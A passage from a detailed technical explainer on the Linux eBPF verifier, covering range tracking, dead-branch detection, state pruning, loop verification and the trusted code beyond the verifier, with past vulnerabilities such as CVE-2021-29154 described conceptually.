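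To add two circular ranges, the verifier adds their bases and adds their sizes. If *x* lies *i* steps after the first base and *y* lies *j* steps after the second, then *x* + *y* lies *i* + *j* steps after the sum of the bases. This holds wherever the ranges lie on the circle, because the bases wrap around exactly as the program's numbers do. Adding 2 to [−1, 3] gives base 1 and size 4, which is [1, 5]. An unsigned interval would have been [0, 2^32 − 1] both before and after the addition. The code by Zingerman (2026) checks only the sizes, and returns the full circle if their sum is too large for the register.

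Circular ranges also improve refinement. If a test shows that a register is not 5, the remaining values form one arc that starts at 6 and wraps around to 4, whereas an ordinary interval can exclude a value only at one of its ends.

The developers debated whether circular ranges were necessary. Koike had first tried to fix errors in the exchange between 32-bit and 64-bit ranges with ordinary conditions, but felt that some corner case was always missing. In the discussion of that patch, Chaignon (2026) offered a fix without circular ranges that passed the same tests and looked easier to follow. Yu replied there that more precise bounds had limited appeal unless compilers produced programs that needed them, but that circular ranges made sense because they simplified the code. Linux 7.2 replaced the eight bounds with two circular ranges, which reduced the numbers per register from ten to six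 and the deduction code from 327 lines to 2.

The new code also uses what is known about the lower half of a register to tighten the bounds on the whole register. As a decimal example, suppose a number is between 7 and 35 and its last digit is 2, 3 or 4, so the smallest it can be is 12. The old method replaced the last digit of the lower bound, which gave 2, and then kept 7 because it was larger. Zingerman's method moves on to the next block of ten and gets 12. In the kernel, each block contains 2^32 numbers.

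Circular ranges are less precise in one respect. Two arcs can overlap in two separate places, and since one arc cannot represent only the two overlaps, the kernel keeps the smaller of the original arcs. For example, if an eight-bit register has an unsigned range of [0, 200] and a signed range of [−106, 50], the old ranges together allow only the unsigned values 0 to 50 and 150 to 200. The new code would keep the arc from −106 to 50, which also includes the unsigned values 201 to 255.

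Other parts of the verifier also had to change. The *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/cnum_defs.h* (2026) dates the first circular-range code to 25 April 2026 and a correction to the following day. The verifier was still comparing minimums and maximums to decide whether an earlier state covered a new one. If an arc crosses both cuts, its minimums and maximums span every number, so the verifier would have treated a register as covered even if all its values lay in the arc's gap. It could then have skipped a path that it had never checked. Zingerman replaced the comparison with a test of whether one arc contains the other, and checked the test with CBMC, a tool that searches C code for violations of a stated property.

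### Contradictions on dead branches

Imprecision can also make the verifier explore a branch that no execution can take. Vishwanathan and colleagues give an example from older kernels. A register had the range [0, 15] and the tnum 1111, so its value had to be 15. The program tested whether the value was at most 10. The verifier used only the range to decide which branches were possible, so it explored both. On the branch where the test succeeded, refinement changed the range to [0, 10]. Reduction then raised the minimum to 15 to match the tnum, producing the range [15, 10], whose minimum is greater than its maximum.

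If no number can satisfy the verifier's description of a value on a branch, that branch can never run. The verifier had no way to represent an empty set of values, though, so it reported an internal error, reset the bounds to allow every value, and continued analysing the branch. This did not make accepted programs unsafe, since the branch never runs. But the verifier might reject a program because of an apparent error there, such as an unbounded array index. It might also reach its limit on explored instructions.

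One such false rejection took down production systems. Cilium, the networking project, connects containers on clusters managed by Kubernetes, software that distributes applications over many machines. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that after a reboot the verifier rejected Cilium's valid programs and an entire cluster lost connectivity. A patch by Chaignon and Vishwanathan on the site of syzbot traces the failure to two consecutive comparisons. The register could hold only 3,584 or 3,840. Its tnum represented this exactly, while its range was [3584, 3840]. Each step then went slightly wrong:

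1. The program tested for 3,584. On the path where the test failed, the range became [3585, 3840], but the tnum still allowed both values.
2. The program tested for 3,840, the only value left. The verifier did not detect this and explored the path where the test failed, with the range [3585, 3839].
3. All numbers in that range begin with the same bits as 3,584, so reduction left 3,584 as the tnum's only member. That lowered the maximum, and the range became [3585, 3584].

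Developers had been fixing such cases one by one since Linux 5.19. Formal proofs had not exposed them because Agni, a tool that proves the verifier's operations sound, checks that refinement keeps every value that can reach a branch. No value can reach a dead branch, so the check passes there regardless of what refinement produces.

If refinement never loses a value that can occur, an empty result means that the branch cannot run, and the verifier can safely skip it. A general fix by Vishwanathan, merged by mid-April 2026, makes the verifier try both sides of a comparison and discard a side if one of its ranges comes out inverted, with its minimum above its maximum. With this fix in place, five earlier ones could be removed without the internal errors returning, although they still helped the verifier predict some branches.

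### Finding the next member of a tnum

Some contradictions never produce an inverted range. For example, the range [7, 9] has no number in common with the tnum x10x, whose members are 4, 5, 12 and 13. But the range lies inside the tnum's overall span of 4 to 13, and reduction changes neither the range nor the tnum. To detect such cases, Vishwanathan and colleagues devised `tnum_step`, a function that returns the smallest member of a tnum greater than a given number. A range [*L*, *U*] shares a value with the tnum *t* exactly when *L* is a member of *t* or `tnum_step`(*t*, *L*) ≤ *U*. In the example, 7 is not a member and the next member, 12, is greater than 9, so the intersection is empty.

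A tnum can have up to 2^64 members, so the function must find the next one after *z* without searching. It first copies the bits of *z* into the unknown positions. For the tnum x10x and *z* = 7 (0111), this gives 0101, or 5. It then finds the highest bit where this candidate differs from *z*. If the candidate has a 1 there, it is already greater than *z*, and clearing the unknown bits below that position gives the answer. Here the candidate has a 0, so no choice of lower bits can make it large enough, and the function must increase an unknown bit further up. It temporarily sets the known bits above that position to 1, then adds 1 just above the position. The carry passes through the known bits, just as adding 1 to 1,999 carries through the nines, and stops at the first unknown bit that is 0. Restoring the known bits and clearing the lower unknown bits gives 1100, or 12.

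Linux first used `tnum_step` in version 7.0-rc2, to fix the Cilium failure. After the first comparison, 3,585 is not a member of the tnum, and the next member, 3,840, is the tnum's largest, so the verifier can record the register as exactly 3,840 and predict the second comparison. The kernel later began using the function to tighten ranges too. In the earlier example of [10, 14] and 1x0x, the function returns 12 as the next member after 10. AI coding agents have since produced a four-line version of the function without branches.

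The researchers also built a complete check for all five domains. The 32-bit ranges complicate it because each one repeats in every block of 2^32 numbers. But any 64-bit range has at most a partial block at each end, with full blocks between them, and the full blocks all allow the same values for the lower 32 bits. The check therefore has to consider at most 12 combinations of ranges, with at most two calls to `tnum_step` for each.

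They added the check to Linux 7.1-rc1 and compared it with the unmodified kernel. In one test, a dead branch contained a loop of 350,000 iterations. The unmodified verifier exceeded its limit of one million instructions and rejected the program, while the modified one accepted it after processing 10. Five other safe programs had forbidden operations, such as a write outside the stack, that depended on a dead branch. The modified verifier accepted all five, which the unmodified one had rejected.

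Those programs were built to trigger the problem. On 5,563 configurations from the kernel's tests and Cilium's, the two verifiers always reached the same verdict, and the check increased average verification time by 1.48%. The case for the check therefore rests on rare failures like Cilium's. The check is still useful with circular ranges. They can represent an empty set, but they exchange only outer bounds with tnums, so an arc that falls into a gap between a tnum's members can go unnoticed.

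## How does the verifier cover every path and ensure that a program ends?

The verifier follows one path at a time, and each conditional jump adds more paths. A program with three `if` statements in a row has eight paths, and one with twenty has 1,048,576. Simulating every path from start to finish would take too long, so the verifier looks for paths it can skip.

### State pruning

Skipping a path because an earlier one already covers it is called state pruning. Tardy and Chaignon (2025), in *Making Sense of State Pruning*, estimate that it accounts for around 15% of the verifier. Their Linux Plumbers Conference slides explain it with a program of six instructions:

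```
1: ...
2: if ... goto 4
3: ...
4: ...
5: ...
6: exit
```

The verifier first simulates the six-instruction path through instruction 3. It then returns to the state it saved at the jump and starts the other branch at instruction 4. Simulating that branch to the exit would take three more instructions, for a total of nine. But the verifier also saved its state when it first reached instruction 4. If that saved state covers the new one, the verifier stops there, having simulated only six instructions.

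A saved state *S* covers a current state *C* at the same instruction if γ(*C*) ⊆ γ(*S*), meaning that every combination of values possible in *C* is also possible in *S*. The program can then do nothing from *C* that it could not do from *S*, which the verifier has already followed to the exit without finding a fault. For example, a saved state in which R1 could be anything from 0 to 10 covers a new one in which R1 is 0, but a saved state in which R1 is 0 does not cover one in which R1 is 7, because the verifier has not checked that value. A register that was uninitialised in the saved state covers any value, because the rest of the program passed the check without being able to read it.

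The verifier makes these comparisons at pruning points, which it chooses during the control-flow pass. They include conditional jumps and their targets, places where an unconditional jump rejoins other code, and function calls. Saving a state at every pruning point would use a lot of memory and slow later comparisons, so since Linux 5.3 the verifier has normally saved a new state only if it has processed at least two jumps and eight instructions since it last saved one. Linux 5.2 had already begun to discard saved states that rarely led to a match, according to Chaignon's *state pruning timeline* (2026).

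### Comparing only what matters

Two paths rarely reach the same instruction with one state fully contained in the other. Most later work on pruning has therefore focused on ignoring differences that cannot affect whether the verifier accepts the program.

One such difference is a value that the program never reads again. A register is live at some point if the program may read its current value later, and dead if the program will overwrite it first or never use it. The slides give this fragment:

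```
4: r6 = r10
5: if r0 == 0 goto 7
6: r6 += -8
7: r7 = 42
8: r0 = *(u64 *)(r6 - 8)
9: exit
```

At instruction 7, R6 points to different stack addresses on the two paths. Instruction 8 reads through R6, so the verifier simulates both paths to the end. If the programmer inserts another `r6 = r10` just before the load, R6 is dead at instruction 7 and the verifier can prune the second path. This makes the program one instruction longer but reduces verification from 13 steps to 12.

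The kernel finds live registers by working backwards from each read to the write that produced the value. Linux 4.14 did this during the main simulation. Since Linux 6.15, a separate pass has done it beforehand, which is possible because each instruction names the registers it uses. Stack slots are harder to track because a program can compute a stack address, and the verifier then needs the address's possible values to determine which slot the program reads. LWN's *Weekly Edition for December 25, 2025* describes stack tracking that was still interwoven with the main simulation for this reason. In 2026, Starovoitov merged a replacement that also analyses the stack in advance, in four-byte units.

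Even a live number may not matter. Suppose R7 points to a map value:

```
r6 = 1
if r0 == 0 goto store
r6 = 2
store: *(u64 *)(r7 + 0) = r6
```

R6 is live at the store and differs between the paths, but writing 1 is as safe as writing 2. If the program added R6 to a pointer, its value would affect the address, and the verifier would have to check it on both paths. Linux 5.3 introduced precision marks to separate these cases. When a check depends on a scalar, the verifier marks the scalar as precise, then works back through the instructions on that path and marks whatever contributed to its value. At `r6 += r5` it also marks R5, and at `r6 = 2` it stops, because a constant doesn't depend on any other value. When the verifier compares states, it ignores the values of unmarked scalars. As Edward Cree explained in a comment on *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel* (2019), it still computes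 exact bounds for every scalar and ignores them only for pruning. Until Linux 6.2, it compared the values of all scalars in any program with more than one function.

Both methods depend on the verifier making every necessary mark. If it misses one, it may prune a path that it has never checked, and it has accepted some unsafe programs for this reason.

### The instruction limits

Pruning often fails to find a match, so the verifier also limits how much work it will do. The limits that programmers meet most often are 4,096 instructions in the program as submitted and one million instructions simulated by the verifier. The second limit counts an instruction again each time a path reaches it.

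Before Linux 5.2 (2019), programs could have at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier rejected any program that required it to simulate more than 131,072. Linux 5.2 raised the simulation limit to one million and let privileged users submit programs of up to that length. A program of a few hundred instructions can exceed the simulation limit if it has many branches, even though a program without branches can be as long as the limit itself.

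Unprivileged users' programs are still limited to 4,096 instructions, according to the kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. The limit of one million simulated instructions applies to them too, but pruning helps them less because the verifier stops saving states for an instruction once it has more than 64 (Linux kernel, 2026). The verifier also still rejects any loop in these programs.

### Loops

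The verifier originally refused every loop because an attacker could disable a machine with a program that never ends, according to Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*. Linux has since added several kinds, which divide the work differently between the verifier and a counter that operates while the program runs:

| Mechanism | Linux version | What the verifier proves | What a run-time counter adds |
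|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled loop | All | Every copy of the body is safe | Nothing |
| Bounded loop | 5.3 | Every iteration is safe and the loop ends | Nothing |
| `bpf_loop` | 5.17 | The body is safe however often it runs | At most 8,388,608 iterations |
| Open-coded iterator | 6.4 | The body is safe however often it runs | The iterator runs out of elements |
| `may_goto` | 6.9 | The body and the way out are safe | At most 8,388,608 passes |
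| Timed `may_goto` | 6.15 | The body and the way out are safe | An end after about a quarter of a second |

The compiler unrolls a loop by writing out its body once for each iteration. The number of iterations must be fixed in advance, and a hundred copies of a 50-instruction body would have exceeded the old limit of 4,096 instructions.

Starovoitov submitted the patches for bounded loops in June 2019. They let the verifier follow a backward jump and simulate the next iteration like any other code. The verifier simulates each iteration until the exit condition holds, without separately proving that the loop ends. If it returns to a state that an unfinished earlier iteration already covers, it rejects the program because the loop might never end. The loop counter normally prevents such a match because its value differs on each iteration and the verifier marks it as precise, since it decides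 whether the program leaves the loop.

That method is exact but takes many steps. In eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, a loop of 100 iterations with a 20-instruction body and a few branches uses several thousand steps of the allowance. Another example scans a packet up to the length given in a 16-bit header field. The verifier has to check up to 65,535 iterations of 20 instructions each, or 1.3 million steps, which is more than the allowance. If the programmer caps the scan at 100 bytes, the verifier can accept it.

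The helper `bpf_loop` moves the counting into the kernel. The program passes it a number of iterations and one of its own functions as a callback, which the helper calls repeatedly. The helper is certain to stop, so the verifier only has to check that the callback is safe on every call. The verifier does not use the requested number of iterations. For example, in a test from the Linux kernel's *verifier iterating callbacks*, the program sets an index to 32, asks for 100 iterations of a callback that sets the index to 0, and then reads from a two-byte array at that index. In practice it would always read byte 0, but the verifier also considers the case in which the callback never runs, finds an access at offset 32 and rejects the program.

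Open-coded iterators, added in Linux 6.4, do the same without a callback, so the loop looks like ordinary C. The program creates an iterator, requests elements until it gets null, and destroys the iterator. The verifier treats each request as a fork. On the null branch, the loop is over and the verifier continues to the exit. On the other branch, it simulates the body until the program requests another element. If the state at that point matches one from an earlier request, further iterations cannot produce anything new. Such a match would be grounds for rejection in a bounded loop, but the verifier can accept it here because the kernel requires every iterator to return null eventually.

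A loop body that changes a number on every iteration, such as one that adds up packet lengths, would prevent a match. Since Linux 6.7, the verifier has therefore used widening in these loops, which replaces a value's description with a broader one. If a scalar without a precision mark has changed by the second iteration, the verifier assumes that it could have any value, and the next state then matches. According to LWN, Chaignon said that the Windows implementation of eBPF merges states more generally. Merging can speed up verification, but it can also discard a bound that a safe program needs. Zingerman (2025), in *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it*, called Linux's widening too crude and noted that it gave no bounds for loop counters.

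Loops also make it harder to complete the liveness and precision marks. A patch series sent to Starovoitov describes a loop that begins in state A and can continue to B or C. The verifier tries B first and returns to a state equivalent to A before it has simulated C. A therefore lacks any marks that C will add, and so does B, which depends on A. If the verifier then used B to prune another path, it could ignore a register that C reads. Linux 6.17 therefore finds all loops in advance and passes marks around each one. The same problem affected `bpf_loop`, and a fix merged by Starovoitov included an unsafe program that the verifier had accepted.

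The `may_goto` instruction, added in Linux 6.9 (2024), suits loops that have no natural counter, such as a walk along a linked list. The kernel adds a hidden counter to the program's stack, and the instruction jumps out of the loop when the counter runs out. The verifier must assume that this could happen on any pass, so it checks the exit from each one, including whether the program releases its locks and references on the way out. These checks make the run-time limit safe, even though stopping an eBPF program at an arbitrary instruction would not be.

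Programmers found that `may_goto` did not help with the most common kind of loop. Starovoitov gave the example `for (i = 0; i < 100 && can_loop; i++)`, where `can_loop` stands for the `may_goto` instruction. The verifier still marks `i` as precise because of the comparison with 100, so every iteration has a different state and the verifier goes through all 100 as before.

### Covering a loop in two visits

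Compilers solve a similar problem with scalar evolution, which expresses a variable's value as a formula in the number of iterations. *Using SCEV to establish pre and post-conditions over BPF code* (Fastabend, 2019) proposed it for the verifier soon after bounded loops arrived. A comment on LWN's *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel* suggested that user space could instead supply facts that hold on every iteration, and the kernel would only check them.

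Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, presented a working version of Fastabend's idea. Before the main simulation, it goes through each loop body with symbols in place of values. If every path through the body changes a register by the same constant, the register's value after *k* iterations is

*r*_*k* = *r*_0 + *k* · *slope*

Here, *r*_0 is the value on entry and *slope* is the change per iteration. If the paths give different results, the register has no formula. The analysis handles inner loops first, and when it analyzes an outer loop, it treats any register that an inner loop changes as unknown.

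Zingerman's example counts from 0 to 999:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < 1000) {
    ...
    i++;
}
```

The slope is 1, so the loop ends after (1000 − 0)/1 = 1,000 iterations. When the main simulation first reaches the top of the loop, the verifier widens `i` to [0, 1000], which covers every value it can have there. The test leaves [0, 999] for the body, and the increment changes the range to [1, 1000]. That lies inside [0, 1000], so the state at the top of the loop already covers it, and the verifier finishes checking the loop after two visits instead of about a thousand. After the loop, it can set `i` to exactly 1,000. The same method gives a formula for a pointer that advances by 8 on each iteration.

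The method creates extra exit states when another register has no formula. Suppose the body also computes `p = f(p)`. A widened `i` might be 999 on any iteration, so the verifier has to consider leaving the loop each time, with a different `p`. This gives it 1,000 exit states to follow, while ordinary simulation gives it one. Zingerman solved this with a countdown that keeps the verifier in the loop until the last iteration. This restores the single exit state, but the verifier again has to simulate the iterations one by one. It could instead widen `p` to any value, but it would then reject programs that need a bound on `p`.

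Zingerman tested the prototype on 6,705 programs: 4,656 from the kernel's own tests, 1,540 from Meta, 375 from task schedulers and 134 from Cilium. The existing verifier needed more than 10,000 steps for only 382 of them. The prototype cut the number of steps by more than half for 89 of these 382 programs and by 10 to 50% for another 54, and changed it by less than 10% for 163. In the best cases, the number fell from between 230,000 and 340,000 steps to between 10,000 and 41,000.

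But the prototype rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepted. Five of them hit the limit of one million steps, and the other 33 failed before reaching it, 12 of them in copies of one memory-allocation function. Another 33 programs still passed but took more steps, including four versions of one scheduler's start-up code that took 6 to 12 times as many. The 38 rejected programs are only 0.6% of the total, but the *BPF Design Q&A* promises that later kernels will accept every program that earlier ones accepted, so each rejection is a fault that the developers have to fix.

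Scalar evolution has since reached the main kernel. On 8 November, *Linux 7.4-rc2* (Torvalds, 2026) listed a change by Starovoitov that preserves the checked range of a packet pointer in a counted loop. The Linux kernel development tree also handles 32-bit counters and copies of a loop counter, which the prototype did not. It uses the formulas outside loops too, to find registers whose values depend on each other, and no longer gives ids to equal scalars. Zingerman's figures describe the prototype, so they do not measure how many programs this newer code rejects or how much work it saves.

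### How long an accepted program can run

A program that is certain to end may still run for too long. For ordinary bounded loops, the verifier's limit of one million simulated instructions also limits the running time. The verifier prunes a path only against states that it has followed to the end, so no run can pass through the same simulated step twice or execute more than one million eBPF instructions. At one nanosecond per instruction, that would take a millisecond, plus any time spent in helpers.

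Mechanisms that check a loop body once or twice remove this connection. A commenter on *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (2018) had already warned that a few nested loops could run for billions of iterations. A `bpf_loop` callback can itself call `bpf_loop`. Two levels allow 2^46 iterations, which would take more than 19 hours at one nanosecond each, and three levels would take over 18,000 years. Scalar evolution raises the same concern, because the verifier can accept a loop of a thousand iterations or a trillion after two visits unless the kernel sets a separate maximum.

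Jia, Sahu, Oswald and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) by nesting calls to `bpf_loop` in a program that the verifier accepted. The program ran for so long that the kernel reported a stall in read-copy-update (RCU). Until such a program ends, the kernel cannot free the objects that RCU protects, and the processor running it might be unable to do other work. The program broke none of the verifier's rules, since it would have ended eventually. The authors took this as evidence that static checking alone cannot protect the kernel.

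The demonstration needed administrative rights because unprivileged users cannot call `bpf_loop`. That makes it less useful to an attacker, but a programmer with those rights could write such a loop by mistake.

Kernel developers have responded by limiting running time. In Linux 6.15 (2025), Dwivedi added the timed form of `may_goto`, which periodically reads the clock and leaves the loop after about 250 milliseconds. That is still long for some hooks. If a processor handles a million packets per second, 250,000 would arrive while an XDP program ran for that long. The timer also does not limit loops written with `bpf_loop`. In 2025, Sahu and other researchers proposed patches that would let the kernel stop any eBPF program while it is running, which is harder because the kernel would also have to release any locks and references the program holds.

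## What must be trusted besides the verifier?

The verifier is only one part of eBPF's trusted computing base, which is all the code that must be correct for a safety guarantee to hold. The kernel functions that an eBPF program can call, such as the helper `bpf_loop`, are also part of it. They are ordinary C code, and the verifier does not analyse them. At each call it only checks the arguments and gives the result a type, so a program can pass every check and still crash the kernel if the function is faulty. A bug in the JIT compiler can also make an accepted program unsafe, because the compiler translates the program into machine code after the verifier has checked it.

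### Helper prototypes

For each helper, a kernel developer writes a prototype that describes its arguments and result. This is the one for map lookups, slightly shortened:

```c
const struct bpf_func_proto bpf_map_lookup_elem_proto = {
    .func      = bpf_map_lookup_elem,
    .ret_type  = RET_PTR_TO_MAP_VALUE_OR_NULL,
    .arg1_type = ARG_CONST_MAP_PTR,
    .arg2_type = ARG_PTR_TO_MAP_KEY,
};
```

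The prototype for the map lookup helper requires the first argument to be a map and the second to point to enough readable memory for one of the map's keys. Its return type includes `_OR_NULL`, so the verifier requires programs to test the result for null. If the developer had left out `_OR_NULL`, the verifier would accept programs without that test, and they would read through a null pointer the first time a key was missing. The verifier never compares the prototype with the helper's C code. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier guarantees valid arguments, and developers must think through the safety of any function they expose.

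Daniel Borkmann, one of the eBPF maintainers, fixed an error of this kind in September 2024. Programs can keep constants in a read-only map, and the verifier treats them as known values. Some helpers, such as `bpf_strtol`, which converts text to a number, write their result through a pointer argument. The verifier checked that argument as if the helper only read from it, so it accepted pointers into read-only maps. A program could then change a number that the verifier had assumed was constant, such as an array index.

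Developers sometimes find missing annotations just by reading the prototypes. In an exchange with Zesen Liu in December 2025, Amery Hung, who works on the verifier, noticed that the prototype of `bpf_kallsyms_lookup_name` did not mark its first argument as read-only.

### Kfuncs and type information

Since Linux 5.13 (2021), eBPF programs have also been able to call kfuncs, ordinary kernel functions that a developer has opened to them. For these functions, the verifier uses BTF (BPF Type Format) instead of a handwritten prototype. BTF is a compact record of the kernel's data types and function signatures that the build tools generate.

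C types leave out much of what the verifier needs. For instance, a signature with a pointer and an integer does not show that the integer is the size of the memory at the pointer. *BPF Kernel Functions (kfuncs)*, in the kernel's documentation, describes two ways to add this information. A developer can put a suffix on a parameter's name, such as `__sz` for a size, or attach flags to the whole function. The verifier takes these annotations on trust, and leaving one out can make an unsafe program acceptable:

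| Annotation | What the verifier does | Possible result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `KF_ACQUIRE` | Makes the program release the returned object | The object stays in memory permanently |
| `KF_RET_NULL` | Demands a null test on the result | The program reads through a null pointer |
| `KF_SLEEPABLE` | Allows the call only in programs that may sleep | The program sleeps where the kernel must not |
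| `__k` | Requires a constant, and keeps calls with different constants apart during pruning | The verifier skips a path on which an object has a different size |

The last one matters for `bpf_obj_new`, which allocates an object whose size depends on a type number. If the verifier pruned a path on which that number differed from the one on the path it had already checked, it could miss an access beyond the end of a smaller object.

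Another flag, `KF_TRUSTED_ARGS`, restricts which pointers a program may pass to a kfunc. A pointer counts as trusted if the kernel passed it to the program as an argument of certain hooks, or if an acquiring kfunc returned it. A pointer read from another kernel object usually does not count, because the object it points to may already be gone. Kfuncs originally had this protection only if their developers set the flag. A change by Puranjay Mohan made it the default in Linux 7.0 (2026), so a forgotten annotation is now more likely to make the verifier reject a safe program than accept an unsafe one. As a side effect, the verifier now rejects null arguments to four functions for tracking network connections, which previously returned an error for them.

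The verifier leaves some checks to the kfunc. With the weaker flag `KF_RCU`, the verifier guarantees that an object's memory is still valid, but the object's reference count may already be zero, so the kfunc has to check for that. Some kfuncs can deliberately crash or reboot the machine, and the verifier accepts calls to them if the user has the right to reboot the system.

BTF can be wrong too. *Fix kfunc implicit arg inject type detection to prevent invalid pointer deref* (Solodrai, 2026) is a reply to a patch for an error that began in pahole, a tool that generates BTF. Some kfuncs have a hidden argument that the kernel fills in with a pointer to information about the calling program. The verifier recognised this argument by comparing its type in the kernel module's BTF with the type in the kernel's own BTF. Because pahole 1.30 produced incorrect type information for modules, the comparison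 could fail and leave the function with an invalid pointer.

### Errors inside the functions

Even a correctly annotated function can mishandle arguments that the verifier has approved. In the 2023 paper that described nested `bpf_loop` calls, Jia and colleagues also demonstrated this with `bpf_sys_bpf`, a helper that lets eBPF programs make some of the requests that processes make through the `bpf()` system call. The helper takes a pointer to a union, a block of memory that holds different fields for different requests. The verifier checked this pointer but not the pointers stored inside the union. When Jia and colleagues put a null pointer in one of the union's fields, the helper followed it and crashed the kernel. The error also let an attacker read arbitrary kernel memory.

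A similar fault in a kfunc lasted until May 2026. `bpf_verify_pkcs7_signature` checks a digital signature. It receives the data and the signature as dynptrs, which are objects that describe a region of memory. If the region is not contiguous, the internal function that looks up its address returns null. The kfunc passed this null on without testing for it, so a security program could crash the kernel. The verifier would have rejected an eBPF program that made the same mistake.

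A helper call in one program can also cause another program to run, although the verifier checked the two separately. Chintamaneni, Somaraju and Williams examine this nesting in *Unsafe kernel extension composition via BPF program nesting*. The verifier limits each program's stack use, but nested programs may share one kernel stack, and their combined use can exceed what any single check allowed for.

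### The case against verification

Jia and colleagues argue that this interface undermines the whole approach. The verifier can only handle a restricted language, so developers who want eBPF to do more add unverified kernel functions, which Jia and colleagues call "escape hatches". Each new function makes eBPF more useful but moves work out of the code that the verifier checks, so by their argument even a perfect verifier would not solve the problem.

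They counted 249 helpers in Linux 5.18 (2022), and about 50 more were being added every two years. At that rate, they expected the interface to be as wide as the system call interface within a decade. To measure complexity, they counted the functions that each helper can reach, directly or through other functions. Some helpers reach none, but 52.2% reach at least 30 and 34.5% reach at least 500. `bpf_sys_bpf` reaches 4,845. These counts are minimums because the analysis could not follow calls through function pointers.

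A search of the kernel's commit logs for 2021 and 2022 found 40 security-related fixes, 22 for the verifier and 18 for helpers. Six of the seven null-pointer errors were in helpers, and all five leaks of kernel addresses came from the verifier.

These figures show that passing the verifier does not make a program safe. They are weaker evidence for the paper's other claim, that the verifier has become a liability. A helper's call graph consists largely of existing kernel code, much of which ordinary processes can already reach through system calls. The number of errors also doesn't show how many accidents or attacks the verifier prevented. Without it, a program could write directly to any kernel address and wouldn't need a faulty helper. Any replacement would also need some trusted functions to give programs access to the kernel. Jia and colleagues accept this and propose a more expressive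 language that needs fewer of them, an idea later developed in the Rex system.

The maintainers treat exposed functions as kernel code that people have to review. A program can call only the functions listed for its type. The kernel's header file now describes the set of helpers as effectively frozen and directs developers to kfuncs instead. This has stopped the growth that Jia and colleagues measured, but it has moved new functions to an interface that they considered riskier, because many kfuncs were not written with eBPF in mind. However, kfuncs carry no promise of stability, so maintainers can change or remove one that proves unsafe. That is much harder with a helper because of the promise to keep old programs working.

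Another approach is to write more of the functionality in eBPF itself. The eBPF changes for Linux 7.3 include a new bitmap in libarena, a library of data structures for eBPF programs (Borkmann, 2026, *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h*). The verifier checks the code in such a library along with the program that uses it.

### One set of argument checks

Until 2026 the verifier used separate code to check calls to helpers and calls to kfuncs. Both checkers had to confirm, for example, that a timer belonged to the map passed with it. A developer could therefore correct a rule in one place and forget to correct it in the other.

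The verifier previously worked out the type of each kfunc argument from BTF every time it checked a call, which could happen many times as it followed different paths. *Generate bpf_func_proto for kfunc* (Hung, 2026) proposed 18 patches that make the verifier do this once, before the main simulation, and store the result in the same kind of prototype that helpers use. The prototype now has room for 12 arguments instead of five. Linux 7.3 merged much of this code. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives the kernel's release date as 18 October.

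The merger left two lists of argument types, with code to translate between them, which a follow-up patch by Hung combines into one. Sharing code also made it possible for the verifier to confuse a kfunc with a helper, because the kernel identifies a helper by its number in a list and a kfunc by its number in BTF, and the two numbers can coincide. Another of Hung's patches therefore makes the verifier check whether a function is a helper or a kfunc before applying any rule meant for a particular helper.

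Unified checking makes the verifier less likely to enforce an annotation in one place and ignore it in another. It does not catch a wrong annotation, because the generated prototype copies whatever the BTF contains.

### Changes after the check

The verifier checks bytecode, but the processor runs machine code that the JIT compiler produces from it. Suppose a program limits an index with `r1 &= 7` before reading from an eight-byte array. The verifier correctly concludes that R1 is at most 7. If the compiler produces an instruction that leaves a higher bit set, the program can still read beyond the array. According to Gbadamosi and colleagues, the compiler mostly adds no extra instructions. This makes programs fast, but it also means that no run-time check catches such an error.

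The kernel also rewrites the bytecode between verification and compilation. For example, it adds the hidden counter for `may_goto` and replaces some function calls with a few instructions that do the same work. A bug fixed in May 2026 affected lookups in per-CPU arrays, which keep a separate copy of each value for every processor. The kernel replaced the lookup call with instructions that contained the array's index limit as a constant. If the array was stored inside another map, user space could swap it for a smaller one. The constant did not change, so a lookup could go past the end of the new array.

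Sometimes the verifier accepts an operation only because the JIT compiler will make it safe. For instance, a program may read through an untrusted pointer because the compiler adds a table entry that tells the kernel where to continue if the read faults. Borkmann lists fixes in Linux 7.3 to ensure that every such read has an entry, along with fixes to related code in the compilers for x86, arm64, RISC-V and s390.

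Where no JIT compiler is available, the kernel can run bytecode in an interpreter, which has also had errors. Bytecode can call functions more than 32,767 instructions away, but until May 2026 the kernel stored the distance in 16 bits for the interpreter. Longer distances lost their upper bits, so those calls went to the wrong place.

### The branch error of 2021

A vulnerability in the x86 compilers, CVE-2021-29154, shows how a translation error can defeat a correct check. An x86 jump contains a displacement, which is the distance in bytes from the end of the jump to its target. A conditional jump takes two bytes if the displacement is between −128 and 127, and six bytes otherwise. A jump's size therefore depends on its displacement, which in turn depends on the sizes of the jumps in between, so the compiler makes several passes over the program. It starts with generous size estimates and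 shortens jumps where it can. When two passes give the same total size, it treats every instruction's position as final and makes one last pass to write out the code.

This works if jumps can only get shorter. Backward jumps broke that rule because the compiler updated its table of positions during each pass. When it reached a backward jump, it had already updated the target's position but still had the jump's own position from the previous pass.

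Suppose a jump ended at byte 226 in the previous pass and its target was at byte 100. The distance was 126, so the short form was enough. In the current pass, an earlier jump shrank by four bytes, which moved the target to byte 96. The later jump would also move back by four bytes, so the distance should have stayed at 126. But the compiler subtracted the target's new position from the jump's old one, got 226 − 96 = 130, and chose the long form. This added back the four bytes saved by the earlier jump, so the total size did not change.

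The compiler could therefore stop too early. If instructions moved again during the last pass, other jumps could get displacements based on their old positions and land a few bytes away from their targets. x86 instructions vary in length, so such a jump can land in the middle of one. The processor then reads the remaining bytes as different instructions, and an attacker can influence those bytes by choosing the constants in the program. The attacker's code would run in the kernel even though the verifier had made no mistake.

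In April 2021, Piotr Krysiuk, who had found the error, made the compiler check every position during the last pass and reject the program if any had moved.

### Proofs about compilers and interpreters

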